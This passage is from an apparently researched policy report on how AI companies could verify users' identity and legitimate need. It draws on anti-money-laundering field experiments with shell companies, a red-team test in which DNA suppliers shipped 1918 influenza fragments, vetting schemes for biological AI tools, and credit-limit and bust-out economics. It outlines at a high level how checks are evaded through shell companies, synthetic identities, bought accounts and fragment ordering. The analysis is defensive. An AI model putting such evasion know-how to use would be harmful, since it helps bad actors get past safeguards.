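| Baseline | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| Offer to pay extra | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |

The corrupt official was as likely as the Norwegian to get an offer without ID. The terrorism profile got fewer such offers, mainly because more providers ignored the email. Among providers that replied, about 34 percent asked the baseline customer for certified ID, against 33 percent for the corruption profile and 37 percent for the terrorism profile. So some providers avoided a customer who looked dangerous, but those that replied barely changed what they asked for. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*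 (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) stresses that compliance fell when customers offered to pay extra. Providers did ask these customers for certified ID less often, but they also made them fewer offers without any ID.

Providers' failure to reply is hard to interpret. Allred and colleagues sent those providers a neutral follow-up asking whether they still served international customers, and fewer than 5 percent answered, so most were probably not screening anyone. The researchers also stopped before buying, so a provider could in theory have asked for a passport later. Sharman had previously gone to the final step with 45 firms, and none changed its requirements.

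The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules on company ownership. Offers without ID rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two pools of providers differed, so the decline may not be real, but the results show no clear improvement. Public registers of owners, a popular reform, often relied on owners to declare themselves; the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, among the entries made without proof.

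The evidence so far concerns firms that sell companies, and banks might be more careful. To find out, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up 12 real shell companies and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts. *Banking bad?* reports that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The amount of money on offer made just as little difference, so greed is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that banks follow fixed routines.

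ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that terrorism risk led banks to refuse more inquiries and leave more unanswered. But banks tended to accept or reject risky companies outright when they should have investigated them further. About a third of their requests for more documents didn't specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so a passport from any representative might have been enough.

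### Do the rules reduce crime?

Ronald Pol is the best-known critic of anti-money-laundering rules. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that criminal funds total $3 trillion a year, that authorities intercept about $3 billion, and that compliance costs more than $300 billion.

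Pol admits that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive". But official estimates of recovery are also low. FREE Policy Briefs cites a 2011 UN figure of around 0.2 percent, and Pol's article on interest.co.nz cites a 2016 Europol figure of 1.1 percent. Even if Pol's recovery figure were ten times too low, compliance costs would still be ten times the money recovered.

But recovered money may be a poor measure of whether the rules work. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that they work mainly by forcing criminals to use costly workarounds, which act as a tax on crime. A drug dealer who pays a launderer 20 percent (an invented figure) earns less from every sale, even if the police seize nothing. This is a good objection to judging the rules by seizures alone, but showing that they are worth their cost would require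 measuring the tax and showing that it reduces crime. Haak's *To Launder or Not to Launder* (2025) models the criminal's choice mathematically, including how useful dirty money is if the criminal spends it without laundering it. The model can clarify when deterrence should work, but it doesn't measure how much crime is deterred.

There is also no agreement on what the rules are for. Ferwerda (2018) asked policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors across the EU what the goal was, and they named a range of goals besides reducing money laundering. The amount of money laundered is uncertain too. *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) gives a UN estimate of $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, assessed the American system in several ways and concluded that it is expensive and "seems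 far from effective", though they conceded that effectiveness is hard to measure.

Officials have also become critical. In 2019, FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, spoke of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks, and in 2021 its president complained of a tick-box approach. FATF's 2026 evaluation of Canada was more favorable. AMLP Forum reports that it found significant progress, along with gaps in complex prosecutions.

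In April 2026, FinCEN proposed what it called a fundamental reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), Treasury officials said that existing systems too often measure success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports. They would rather judge a bank by whether it finds serious illicit finance.

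### Four effects of an identity check

An identity check can exclude people on a list, deter people who fear being traced, help investigators afterwards, and make duplicate accounts harder to open. Much of this argument is about whether KYC works, as if it had only one effect. None of the studies above measures the four effects separately, but they offer some indirect evidence.

Exclusion applies to people under sanctions or, at an AI company, to users it has already banned. A provider that doesn't ask for ID can't reliably exclude them. The experiments found that providers often don't ask, but couldn't test how well firms match names against lists, because the customers were invented.

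Many corrupt officials took the trouble to hide behind a company, which is some evidence that criminals fear being traced. However, those officials got around the check and carried on. The people a check deters are much harder to count because they never apply.

The case that identity checks help investigators is stronger. A verified name gives the police somebody to question, and Zimmerman notes that a missing owner is often an insurmountable obstacle for them. An investigation can end in a conviction without recovering any money, so low recovery rates don't show that the checks fail to help. But if Peter's passport is forged, or a stranger has bought his login, investigators who follow the record will reach the wrong person.

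Making duplicate identities hard to get matters most after a ban, when the user may try to come back. Few people can get more than one or two genuine passports, but anyone can own dozens of companies, and each costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Checking a business therefore helps keep a banned user out only if the check identifies the owner. Banks also have to deal with money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts. AMLP Forum reports a British regulator's count of 238,396 suspected mule accounts closed in 2025. Criminals would hardly need so many borrowed accounts if they could easily open their own, so the checks probably do hinder them. The count also suggests that many criminals get around the checks, and AI companies face the same problem when people buy verified accounts.

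### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Once a customer has opened an account, a bank has an advantage over an AI company. It sees payment amounts, dates and counterparties, and it knows many of the patterns that launderers use, such as money that arrives and leaves on the same day. An AI company sees text, which can reveal far more than a payment does about what a user is doing, but does not always show whether the user has permission to do it.

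A bank can also freeze money that is still in the account, but an AI company can't recall an answer. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, closing the account an hour later doesn't remove the explanation from the user's notes. For this kind of request, the company has to rely mostly on the check before access.

Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because an attacker may need the model for days. Anthropic's ban on the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign was closer to freezing a bank account, because the operators lost a tool they were still using, though they kept whatever they had already stolen.

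The shell company experiments bear directly on business verification. Corporate service providers sell companies, and some could presumably supply one old enough to meet Anthropic's one-year rule for small testing firms. This is a good reason for Anthropic to ask for other evidence as well. Similarly, OpenAI's business check is only as good as its ability to identify the people behind the company.

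On the other hand, an attacker has fewer AI companies to try. Suppose each provider has a 10 percent chance of letting an unsuitable customer through, and their decisions are independent. A customer who approaches 22 providers has about a 90 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). With only three AI companies, the chance is 27 percent. The same error rate therefore does less damage in AI, at least while few companies offer the capability and the applicant can't keep coming back under new names.

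This calculation requires a real programme's error rate. An AI company could estimate the rate by copying the experiment. It would hire testers to apply with forged certificates, borrowed contracts and newly bought companies, without telling the reviewers, and count how many get in. It should also vary how risky the applicants look, since a programme that rejects obvious fakes may still treat a suspicious firm like an ordinary one.

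## How can a provider tell whether a user has a legitimate need?

A provider can't see what a user intends, so it has to look for facts that usually go with a good purpose, such as a relevant job or a colleague who will vouch for them. The best evidence comes from someone who knows the user and would lose something by vouching for the wrong person. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have faced this problem for twenty years, but they often haven't asked for such evidence. This evidence also wouldn't expose a trusted employee who turns dangerous.

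A provider can learn little about a user's purpose from identity alone. A user would show the same passport whether a hospital had hired them to test its network or they planned to hold the hospital to ransom. Knowing the user's name helps when the provider can use it to find other facts, such as a criminal conviction or a client who confirms having hired them.

### What does each kind of evidence cost?

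Evidence helps most when honest applicants can get it easily and dishonest ones can't.

| Evidence | Cost to an honest applicant | Cost to a dishonest applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Minutes for someone with a work email address; a self-employed person may have nothing to show | Nothing for a real employee; an outsider has to steal an account or set up a company |
| Professional licence or certificate | Months of study and a fee, or nothing if the applicant already has one | The same for a real one; little for a forgery, unless the provider checks the issuer's register |
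| Published work | Years, and many people in industry can't publish | Years to produce, but minutes to claim someone else's, since publication lists are public |
| Sponsor who vouches | A request, a wait and dependence on the sponsor's goodwill | The applicant has to fool or recruit someone who could lose their own access |
| Stated project | An hour of writing, and disclosure of unpublished plans | Almost nothing, unless the provider contacts the funder or a colleague |
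| Permission to test a system | Little, since a tester should already have it, though the client may object to sharing it | Little for a forged letter; much more if the provider calls the system's owner |

A document is stronger evidence of a legitimate need if the provider checks it with the source. Suppose Peter sends a letter in which a hospital authorises him to attack its network in March. If the provider looks up the hospital's number independently and the hospital confirms the letter, the provider knows that at least one job is legitimate, which no certificate could show. It still doesn't know that Peter will use the model only on that hospital, and his access to the model may outlast the hospital's permission.

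When a user applies, a description of their project is weak evidence of a legitimate need, like any other typed explanation. The description becomes more useful after approval, when the provider can compare it with what the user does.

A simple formula measures how much a piece of evidence helps:

Odds that an applicant is honest after the check = odds before × (share of honest applicants who can show the evidence ÷ share of dishonest applicants who can)

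Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are dishonest (all figures here are invented). If 90 percent of the honest applicants and 30 percent of the dishonest ones can show a work email address, honest applicants are 3 times as likely to pass that check, and it lets through 8,910 honest people and 30 dishonest ones. If 80 percent of the honest applicants and 4 percent of the dishonest ones can produce a sponsor who confirms their story by phone, honest applicants are 20 times as likely to pass, and 7,920 honest people and 4 dishonest ones get through. The sponsor check stops 26 more dishonest people but turns away 990 more honest ones. That trade might be worth making for work on pandemic viruses but not for malware analysis.

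A provider that asks for every kind of evidence can multiply the likelihood ratios only if a dishonest person who passes one check is no more likely than other dishonest people to pass the next. A working virologist with bad intentions passes every check, because the job, the papers, the sponsor and the funded project all come with the same career.

### Making institutions vouch for their scientists

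In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a scheme that relies mainly on sponsors. It covers biological design tools, which are AI models that predict the structure of proteins or generate new proteins and genomes. The scheme adapts banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Its three levels are layers of checking that all apply to every user, unlike the access levels at Anthropic and OpenAI.

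They argue against relying on content filters alone because nobody can yet tell reliably from a biological sequence whether it is dangerous. Users can get around keyword filters. A homology search, which compares a sequence with those of known pathogens, misses harmful designs that don't resemble any of them. Scientists' records of what genes and proteins do are incomplete, and software can't reliably predict whether a new sequence would be toxic or cause disease. A filter will therefore tend to block legitimate research or let misuse through.

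This argument is strong for new proteins but weaker for whole viruses, at least so far. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, point out that when researchers used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, the results were at least 93 percent similar to natural ones. Screening software should recognise sequences that close. The argument also shows only that filters fall short, not that institutions are good at judging people. Feldman and colleagues have softened their position a little. In February, they described a shift "from content inspection to user verification", but in the April journal version they present verification as a supplement to content inspection.

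The first level is institutional gatekeeping. A researcher applies through their university, company or government laboratory, which confirms their identity and role and checks that the proposed use is legitimate. The institution also checks that they aren't on a government exclusion list, such as the US sanctions list. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do these checks. It might look for a biosafety committee, federal research funding and the oversight that comes with it, or a good compliance history. It should require more of institutions when a tool can design whole genomes.

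An institution can also sponsor a visiting scholar or an independent researcher and take responsibility for them. In the April version, small firms can find an established institution to sponsor them, or pay an outside organisation to vet and vouch for them.

An institution that repeatedly vouches for the wrong people could lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would also share a list of banned users and institutions, so that a person who loses access to one tool can't move to another.

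These penalties give an institution a reason to vet carefully, but they may also discourage it from reporting misuse. A university that discovers misuse by one professor would have to weigh reporting it against the risk to everyone else's access. Paid vetting firms have a different weakness, because they earn their fees from the people they approve. Corporate service providers are in much the same position, and they often skipped identity checks.

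Output screening is the second level. The host's software compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it flags a sequence that the user's stated project doesn't explain, the host can freeze the output and have a person review it. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a researcher designing influenza vaccines generates a sequence resembling a viral protein. The software flags it, the reviewer sees that it fits the project, and the work continues. If someone who claimed to study mitochondria (the parts of a cell that produce its energy) generated the same sequence, the host would look more closely.

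The third level is monitoring of behaviour over time. A single odd result may mean nothing, but repeated flags, unexpected access patterns or a drift from the declared research count towards a threshold for review. Once that threshold is reached, a person must decide whether to suspend the user. The April version says that this decision can require considerable expertise, and suggests that the host make it together with the institution, which knows the researcher's other work.

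Feldman and colleagues expect the scheme to work best against people acting alone. They accept that a government could set up a front institution, that an insider could misuse a tool slowly and carefully, and that the thresholds still need tuning on real data. They call the burden on researchers minimal because most would apply only once. This is plausible at a large university with staff to handle the forms, but nobody has measured the burden or the scheme's error rate.

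### How much evidence should each tool require?

Feldman and colleagues let each host decide how much evidence to require for a tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives more specific guidance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published it in January. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and circulated a draft before a workshop in September 2025.

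The developer first assigns the tool to one of four risk levels, according to how much it could help someone do harm, for example by making a virus more dangerous. A tool may belong at a higher level if the developer trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. The requirements then depend on whether users download the whole model or only send requests to a copy the developer hosts.

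| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many organisms' proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity, and probably wouldn't work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
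| 4, high | A model of high-risk pathogen genomes, validated with new experiments on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above the lowest level, hosting a tool reduces the requirement by one step, because the developer keeps control of the model.

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user also takes a call or provides a government ID, and points to publications, conferences or an employer with a relevant mission. For a specific project, the developer checks grant documents or the institution's oversight of the work, or contacts someone else there who knows the plans.

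A call to a colleague is little trouble for an honest applicant and hard for an outsider to fake. But the framework also accepts a "reasonable explanation" from applicants who lack the usual evidence. Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted some flexibility because the usual measures of legitimacy favour well-funded, established institutions. That flexibility also makes it easier for a good liar to get access, and the framework leaves the decision to the reviewer's good-faith judgement.

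Someone also has to pay the reviewers. Academic groups develop many of these tools, and some would struggle to maintain even a simple registration page as staff come and go. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that check users for many developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards.

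Most of the framework's checks come from companies that make DNA to order. Carter and Butchello write that when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer, which is more than the framework requires at its highest level. But in a test of 38 companies, almost none asked for this approval.

### Did DNA companies ask?

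A laboratory orders DNA by sending a company the sequence it wants. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of the smallpox genome, using an invented company name and the address of a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how screening developed before and after that story.

In 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Under its rules, members ask each customer for their institution, shipping address and contact details, and check their name against government lists. If an order contains a sequence from a regulated pathogen, members verify the customer independently and ask about the intended use. In 2017, members committed to supplying such sequences only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.

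The US government's voluntary guidance from 2010 let customers without an institution or publications offer references instead. Some people had proposed a shared list of approved customers, but the government thought it impractical because companies would have to reveal their customers to each other and update the list constantly. A common register of approved AI users would face the same problems.

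Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested how well this voluntary system worked, with the FBI's approval. Their results describe screening as of October 2023, according to UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska. The team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 companies, and fragments of the poison ricin from some of them. Each fragment was legal and harmless by itself. The team disguised the orders only lightly, so a company following the government's guidance should still have recognised them and then contacted the biosafety officer at the customer's institution.

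The customer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology. The shipping address was the office of a nonprofit that had no laboratory, so even a brief check should have raised questions.

Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped fragments of the virus. Together they sent enough to produce it several times over, although doing so would still take laboratory skill. The only company to ask for third-party authorisation did so because it had noticed the ricin, and it shipped the influenza fragments without comment.

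Several weeks after the FBI was due to speak to the companies, the team placed undisguised orders with eight American firms outside the consortium. All eight shipped the orders, and none verified the customer's identity or asked for authorisation.

The test doesn't show how many companies missed the sequences and how many recognised them but chose not to ask. It also reveals little about how well legitimacy checks work, since hardly any company made one. A call to the nonprofit would probably have been enough to check this customer. The danger of the virus is also uncertain because, as Edison and colleagues acknowledge, immunity to related modern strains makes a new 1918 pandemic unlikely.

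Several consortium members later told the team that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because the fragments were legal and individually harmless. They couldn't see what the customer had ordered elsewhere. They also said that holding up orders to ask for authorisation would send customers to less careful competitors. Epstein and colleagues describe a related cost pressure, as the price of DNA kept falling while expert review remained expensive.

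Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that the consortium of DNA suppliers had asked Congress to regulate the industry. Its members didn't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody could tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't explain why so few companies tried to find out. Like a DNA supplier, an AI company that asks for more evidence than its rivals risks losing customers to them.

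A legal duty seems to help. Edison and colleagues report that after France publicised its rules on DNA fragments in 2024, more companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had earlier declined free ones. They give no figures. *How to secure the DNA supply chain* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, shows that weak checks persisted elsewhere. In 2025, its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to their coworking space, and the supplier asked no questions.

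### What are the rules now?

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

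A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards for screening and verifying customers. It will also test suppliers by trying to get past their checks, much as Edison and colleagues did. Until those standards exist, it is hard to know how much evidence of their purpose buyers will need to provide.

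The policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals that use only private money. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the duty, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one bill that covers every supplier. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep American customers.

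Biosecurity experts have welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays their comments from *Science* magazine. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many that laboratories already own.

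### Can personal vetting catch an insider?

The US vets people who handle dangerous pathogens much more strictly than people who buy DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) traces the current rules to two 2002 laws, which require the government to keep a list of pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory that wants to work with anything on the list must register, appoint a responsible official, show that its facilities are safe and keep a strict inventory.

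Each person who needs access also submits fingerprints and personal details. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and other databases for anything that legally disqualifies them, such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or commitment to a mental institution. According to Feldman and colleagues, the government decides whom to exclude, and the laboratory decides which of the remaining people get access and supervises those it approves.

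The programme covers whole genomes but not fragments, so the pseudonymous customer could buy the pieces of the 1918 virus without the FBI clearance that a scientist needs to grow it.

A database search finds only what somebody has recorded, and a person who passes it can become dangerous later. In perhaps the best-known case, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators in September and October 2001, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who held a security clearance and had worked for about two decades at the military's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins had publications, colleagues who would vouch for him and an approved project on anthrax vaccines.

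The FBI's current check dates from the 2002 laws, so it didn't exist when the letters were sent. But Ivins kept working with anthrax for years under the new rules. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts that studied his medical records reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him, and that the Army could have found it by asking. If the FBI was right about Ivins, better vetting might have kept him away from anthrax.

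But the FBI's finding remains in doubt. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in his care, but other people also had access to it. In 2011, a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from, and the Government Accountability Office later criticised the FBI's genetic testing. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The Justice Department eventually cleared him, and he received a settlement worth $5.8 million.

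The spores belonged to a strain that laboratories used for research, so even if the FBI had the wrong man, the sender probably worked in a laboratory or got the spores from someone who did.

Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and regularly afterwards. Colleagues may notice that someone is drinking or making threats, but an AI company sees only how an approved scientist uses the model, unless the institution tells it more.

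Behaviour can be ambiguous even to people who watch it closely. The FBI pointed to the long nights Ivins spent alone in his laboratory shortly before the letters went out. He said he went there to escape trouble at home. A monitoring system might have flagged those nights in 2001, but a reviewer would still have had to decide whether to believe his explanation.

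## When does a clean record justify more trust?

A clean record justifies more trust if a dishonest user would probably have misbehaved by now, or if the user has more to lose by misbehaving than to gain. Lenders can usually count on at least one of these conditions when they raise a borrower's credit limit. AI companies often can't count on either, because a patient attacker may behave perfectly for a year to get one dangerous answer.

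Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises users a higher trust level for good behaviour, so the best evidence on how trust grows with a track record comes from the credit industry.

### How a credit limit grows

When someone applies for a credit card, the bank has their credit score, their credit report and the income they claim. Once they start using the card, the bank also sees every purchase and payment. *More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) describes how American banks use this information in a strategy known as "low-and-grow", in which they give a risky customer a small limit, then raise it depending on how the customer behaves.

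| Credit score | Average limit when the account opens | Average limit five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | $700 | $2,700 |
| Above 760 | $12,000 | About $15,000 |

About 12 percent of cards get an increase each year, and banks initiate roughly 80 percent of the increases themselves.

Banks also favor profitable customers when they raise credit limits. Each quarter, they raise the limits of almost 4 percent of customers who carry debt from month to month, and so pay interest, but only 2 percent of those who always pay in full. Customers whose debt is 30 to 70 percent of their limit are the most likely to get an increase, and being in that range helps about as much as an extra 60 points of credit score. Income seems to matter less than one might expect. *Income and the CARD Act’s Ability-to-pay Rule in the US Credit Card Market* reports that 19 percent of reported falls in income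 came with a limit increase of at least $100 in the same month, compared with 31 percent of rises.

An AI company that sold access by levels would have a similar conflict of interest, because the heaviest users of a dual-use capability might also be the company's best customers. Some governments no longer let banks alone decide when to raise a customer's credit limit. Britain prohibits increases for customers in persistent debt, and Canada requires the customer's consent.

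### Two reasons to trust someone who repays

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, separates two mechanisms that economists often call by the same name. One is sorting, where a lender learns what kind of borrower it has. As an invented example, suppose one borrower in 10 is unreliable and misses a payment in 20 percent of months, while reliable borrowers miss a payment in 1 percent of months. Among borrowers who make every payment for twelve months, only about one in 117 is unreliable.

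The other mechanism is incentive. The borrower repays because a default would end the supply of future loans, and this can work even if the lender learns nothing about the borrower's character. In Cabral's example, a borrower can invest one borrowed dollar in each period. If they repay it with interest, they keep a profit of R − r, where R is the return on the investment and r is the interest rate. If they run off with the dollar, they keep all of it but never borrow again. Repaying is at least as good when:

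(R − r) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1

δ is the weight the borrower puts on the next period compared with this one, from 0 (only this period matters) to nearly 1 (the next period matters almost as much). If the profit is 20 cents, δ has to be at least 0.8.

A smaller loan doesn't change this result. Halving the loan halves what the borrower can steal, but it also halves their profit from every future loan. So a low limit reduces the lender's loss without making a dishonest borrower any more likely to repay. A limit that rises over time does change the incentive, because a borrower who steals a small loan gives up larger ones later.

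### Why trust starts small

Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1980s. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. That person benefits from building a reputation by behaving reliably, and Sobel also describes when they benefit from exploiting it. In one of his cases, a lender doesn't know whether a borrower is a friend or an enemy, and the loans grow gradually.

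*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) considers two partners who are unsure of each other. They jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. If the stakes start low enough, two good partners can build lasting cooperation, no matter how unlikely it seemed at first that either was good.

But the stakes also have to rise slowly. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, show why, using a manager who sets the stakes and a worker who may betray the manager. In a simplified version, a worker who cooperates earns an amount equal to the stakes. A worker who betrays earns x times the stakes, and the relationship ends. Only the worker knows x. A worker with a high x will betray eventually, but would rather wait another period if:

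stakes next period ÷ stakes now > (x − 1) ÷ (δ × x)

For a worker with x = 20 and δ = 0.905, the right-hand side is about 1.05. If the manager raises the stakes by less than about 5 percent per period, this worker does better by betraying now, while the damage is small. If the stakes rise faster, the worker behaves well and waits.

The steps between AI access levels are much larger than that. In OpenAI's August test, a model completed 2.0 percent of advanced cyber requests at Blue and 95.0 percent at Red. Suppose that OpenAI gave Red to users with a clean record at Blue. If we take those percentages, very roughly, as the stakes, a dishonest user with the same δ would wait up to 38 periods for Red rather than misuse Blue.

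A slow schedule is also hard to keep to. Suppose the manager plans one period at low stakes followed by a long, gradual rise, and every bad worker betrays the manager in that first period. Anyone left must be good, so the manager will want to jump to full stakes. But bad workers who expect the jump will behave well in the first period and betray the manager in the second. The plan therefore works only if workers believe the manager will stick to it. An AI company would face the same pressure whenever a good customer with a clean month asked for a faster upgrade.

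Hua and Watson also cite laboratory evidence that people use this strategy. In an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019), people who knew very little about their partners' motives built trust when they could start small and gradually raise the stakes.

### Fingerprints in Malawi

Sorting and incentive both fail if a borrower can default and return under another name. Online marketplaces have the same problem with sellers who open new accounts. In 2007, a state-owned lender in rural Malawi relied mainly on its loan officers to recognise past defaulters. The officers in one study had typically been at their branch for only two years, and when they moved, the lender lost what they knew.

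Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, tested whether fingerprints would help among 3,206 farmers in 214 clubs who were applying for loans to grow paprika. Everyone received training on credit history and was told that defaulters would get no more loans and good borrowers might get larger ones. In about half the clubs, chosen at random, the researchers also took fingerprints, then rescanned one farmer's thumb to show the club that the computer brought up the right name.

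The 1,147 farmers who borrowed received an average of $117 in credit at a farm supplier. The researchers predicted how much of the loan each borrower would repay, based on the borrower's characteristics and how much similar people who weren't fingerprinted had repaid. Among the fifth predicted to repay the least, borrowers who weren't fingerprinted repaid 66.7 percent of their loans on average, while fingerprinted borrowers repaid 92.2 percent. Fingerprinting didn't improve repayment in the other four-fifths, who mostly repaid anyway. Across all borrowers, the effect on final repayment was too small to distinguish from chance.

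Among the riskiest farmers, those who gave fingerprints seem to have borrowed about $18 less, although this estimate is imprecise. They also seem to have diverted less of their fertiliser and other supplies away from paprika, the only crop whose sales the lender could use to collect repayment. Loan officers treated clubs the same whether or not they had given fingerprints, and didn't appear to know which ones had.

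This is good evidence for the incentive mechanism, because the improvement came within a single loan, before the lender had fingerprint records it could use to sort borrowers. Both groups had heard the same warning, but it was more believable to farmers who couldn't return under a new name. Giné and colleagues estimate that the benefits were 2.34 times the cost.

Tying a record to a real person may make the threat of a ban more effective against users who will want access again. These farmers had few other sources of formal credit and wanted another loan the following year, so they had a reason to repay. An attacker who needs the model only once has no similar reason to follow the rules.

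### Building a record in order to abuse it

A borrower can also repay for years while planning to steal later. In this kind of fraud, called a bust-out, the borrower builds a good record, waits for higher credit limits, borrows as much as possible and disappears.

Many bust-outs involve a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details. According to TransUnion's *What is Synthetic Identity Fraud?*, a criminal might take a real Social Security number, often a child's or a dead person's, and add a false name, address and date of birth. TransUnion's *Looking Ahead* says that fraudsters in Britain then start with something small, such as a mobile phone contract, pay on time, and default once larger products become available.

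At the average credit limits for risky American borrowers, a fraudster can gain more by waiting to steal. Suppose the fraudster values a dollar received a year from now at 90 cents today. Stealing $2,700 in five years is then worth about $1,590 today, more than twice the $700 available on the first day. This calculation leaves out the cost of maintaining the account and the risk of discovery, but a fraudster can run many accounts at once.

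One lender's trust in a borrower can also lead others to trust them. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025) cites a finding that lenders raise limits on existing cards when a borrower opens a new one elsewhere, probably because the new approval suggests the borrower is creditworthy. If AI companies treated each other's approvals as evidence, one company's mistaken approval could lead others to make the same mistake.

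Nobody knows exactly how much lenders lose to synthetic identities. A study by Mitek and Datos Insights, reported by CFO Dive, projects that American losses on unsecured credit will exceed $3.1 billion in 2026, up from $1.8 billion in 2020. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives the study's 2025 figure as $2.94 billion and its growth estimate as roughly 16 percent a year. That estimate doesn't match the loss figures, which rose by only about 10 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, so it may refer to something other than money lost.

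Other estimates are much higher. Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* cites industry estimates of $20 billion to $40 billion a year, alongside TransUnion's figure of $3.3 billion for American lenders' "exposure" in the year ending 2024. Exposure is the total that lenders could lose, rather than what they have lost, and TransUnion estimates it with its own formula, according to Banking Exchange's *Lenders increasingly targeted by fake identity scams*. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) warns that its estimates cover only some kinds of credit, so the true exposure may be larger.

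This fraud is hard to measure partly because an invented person can't report it, and a lender may mistake it for an ordinary unpaid debt. Mitek, Equifax and TransUnion also sell fraud detection, so they have a reason to stress the problem. These figures don't separate bust-outs from accounts that fraudsters empty immediately, so they can't show how often a long clean record turns out to be false.

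### What do twelve clean months show?

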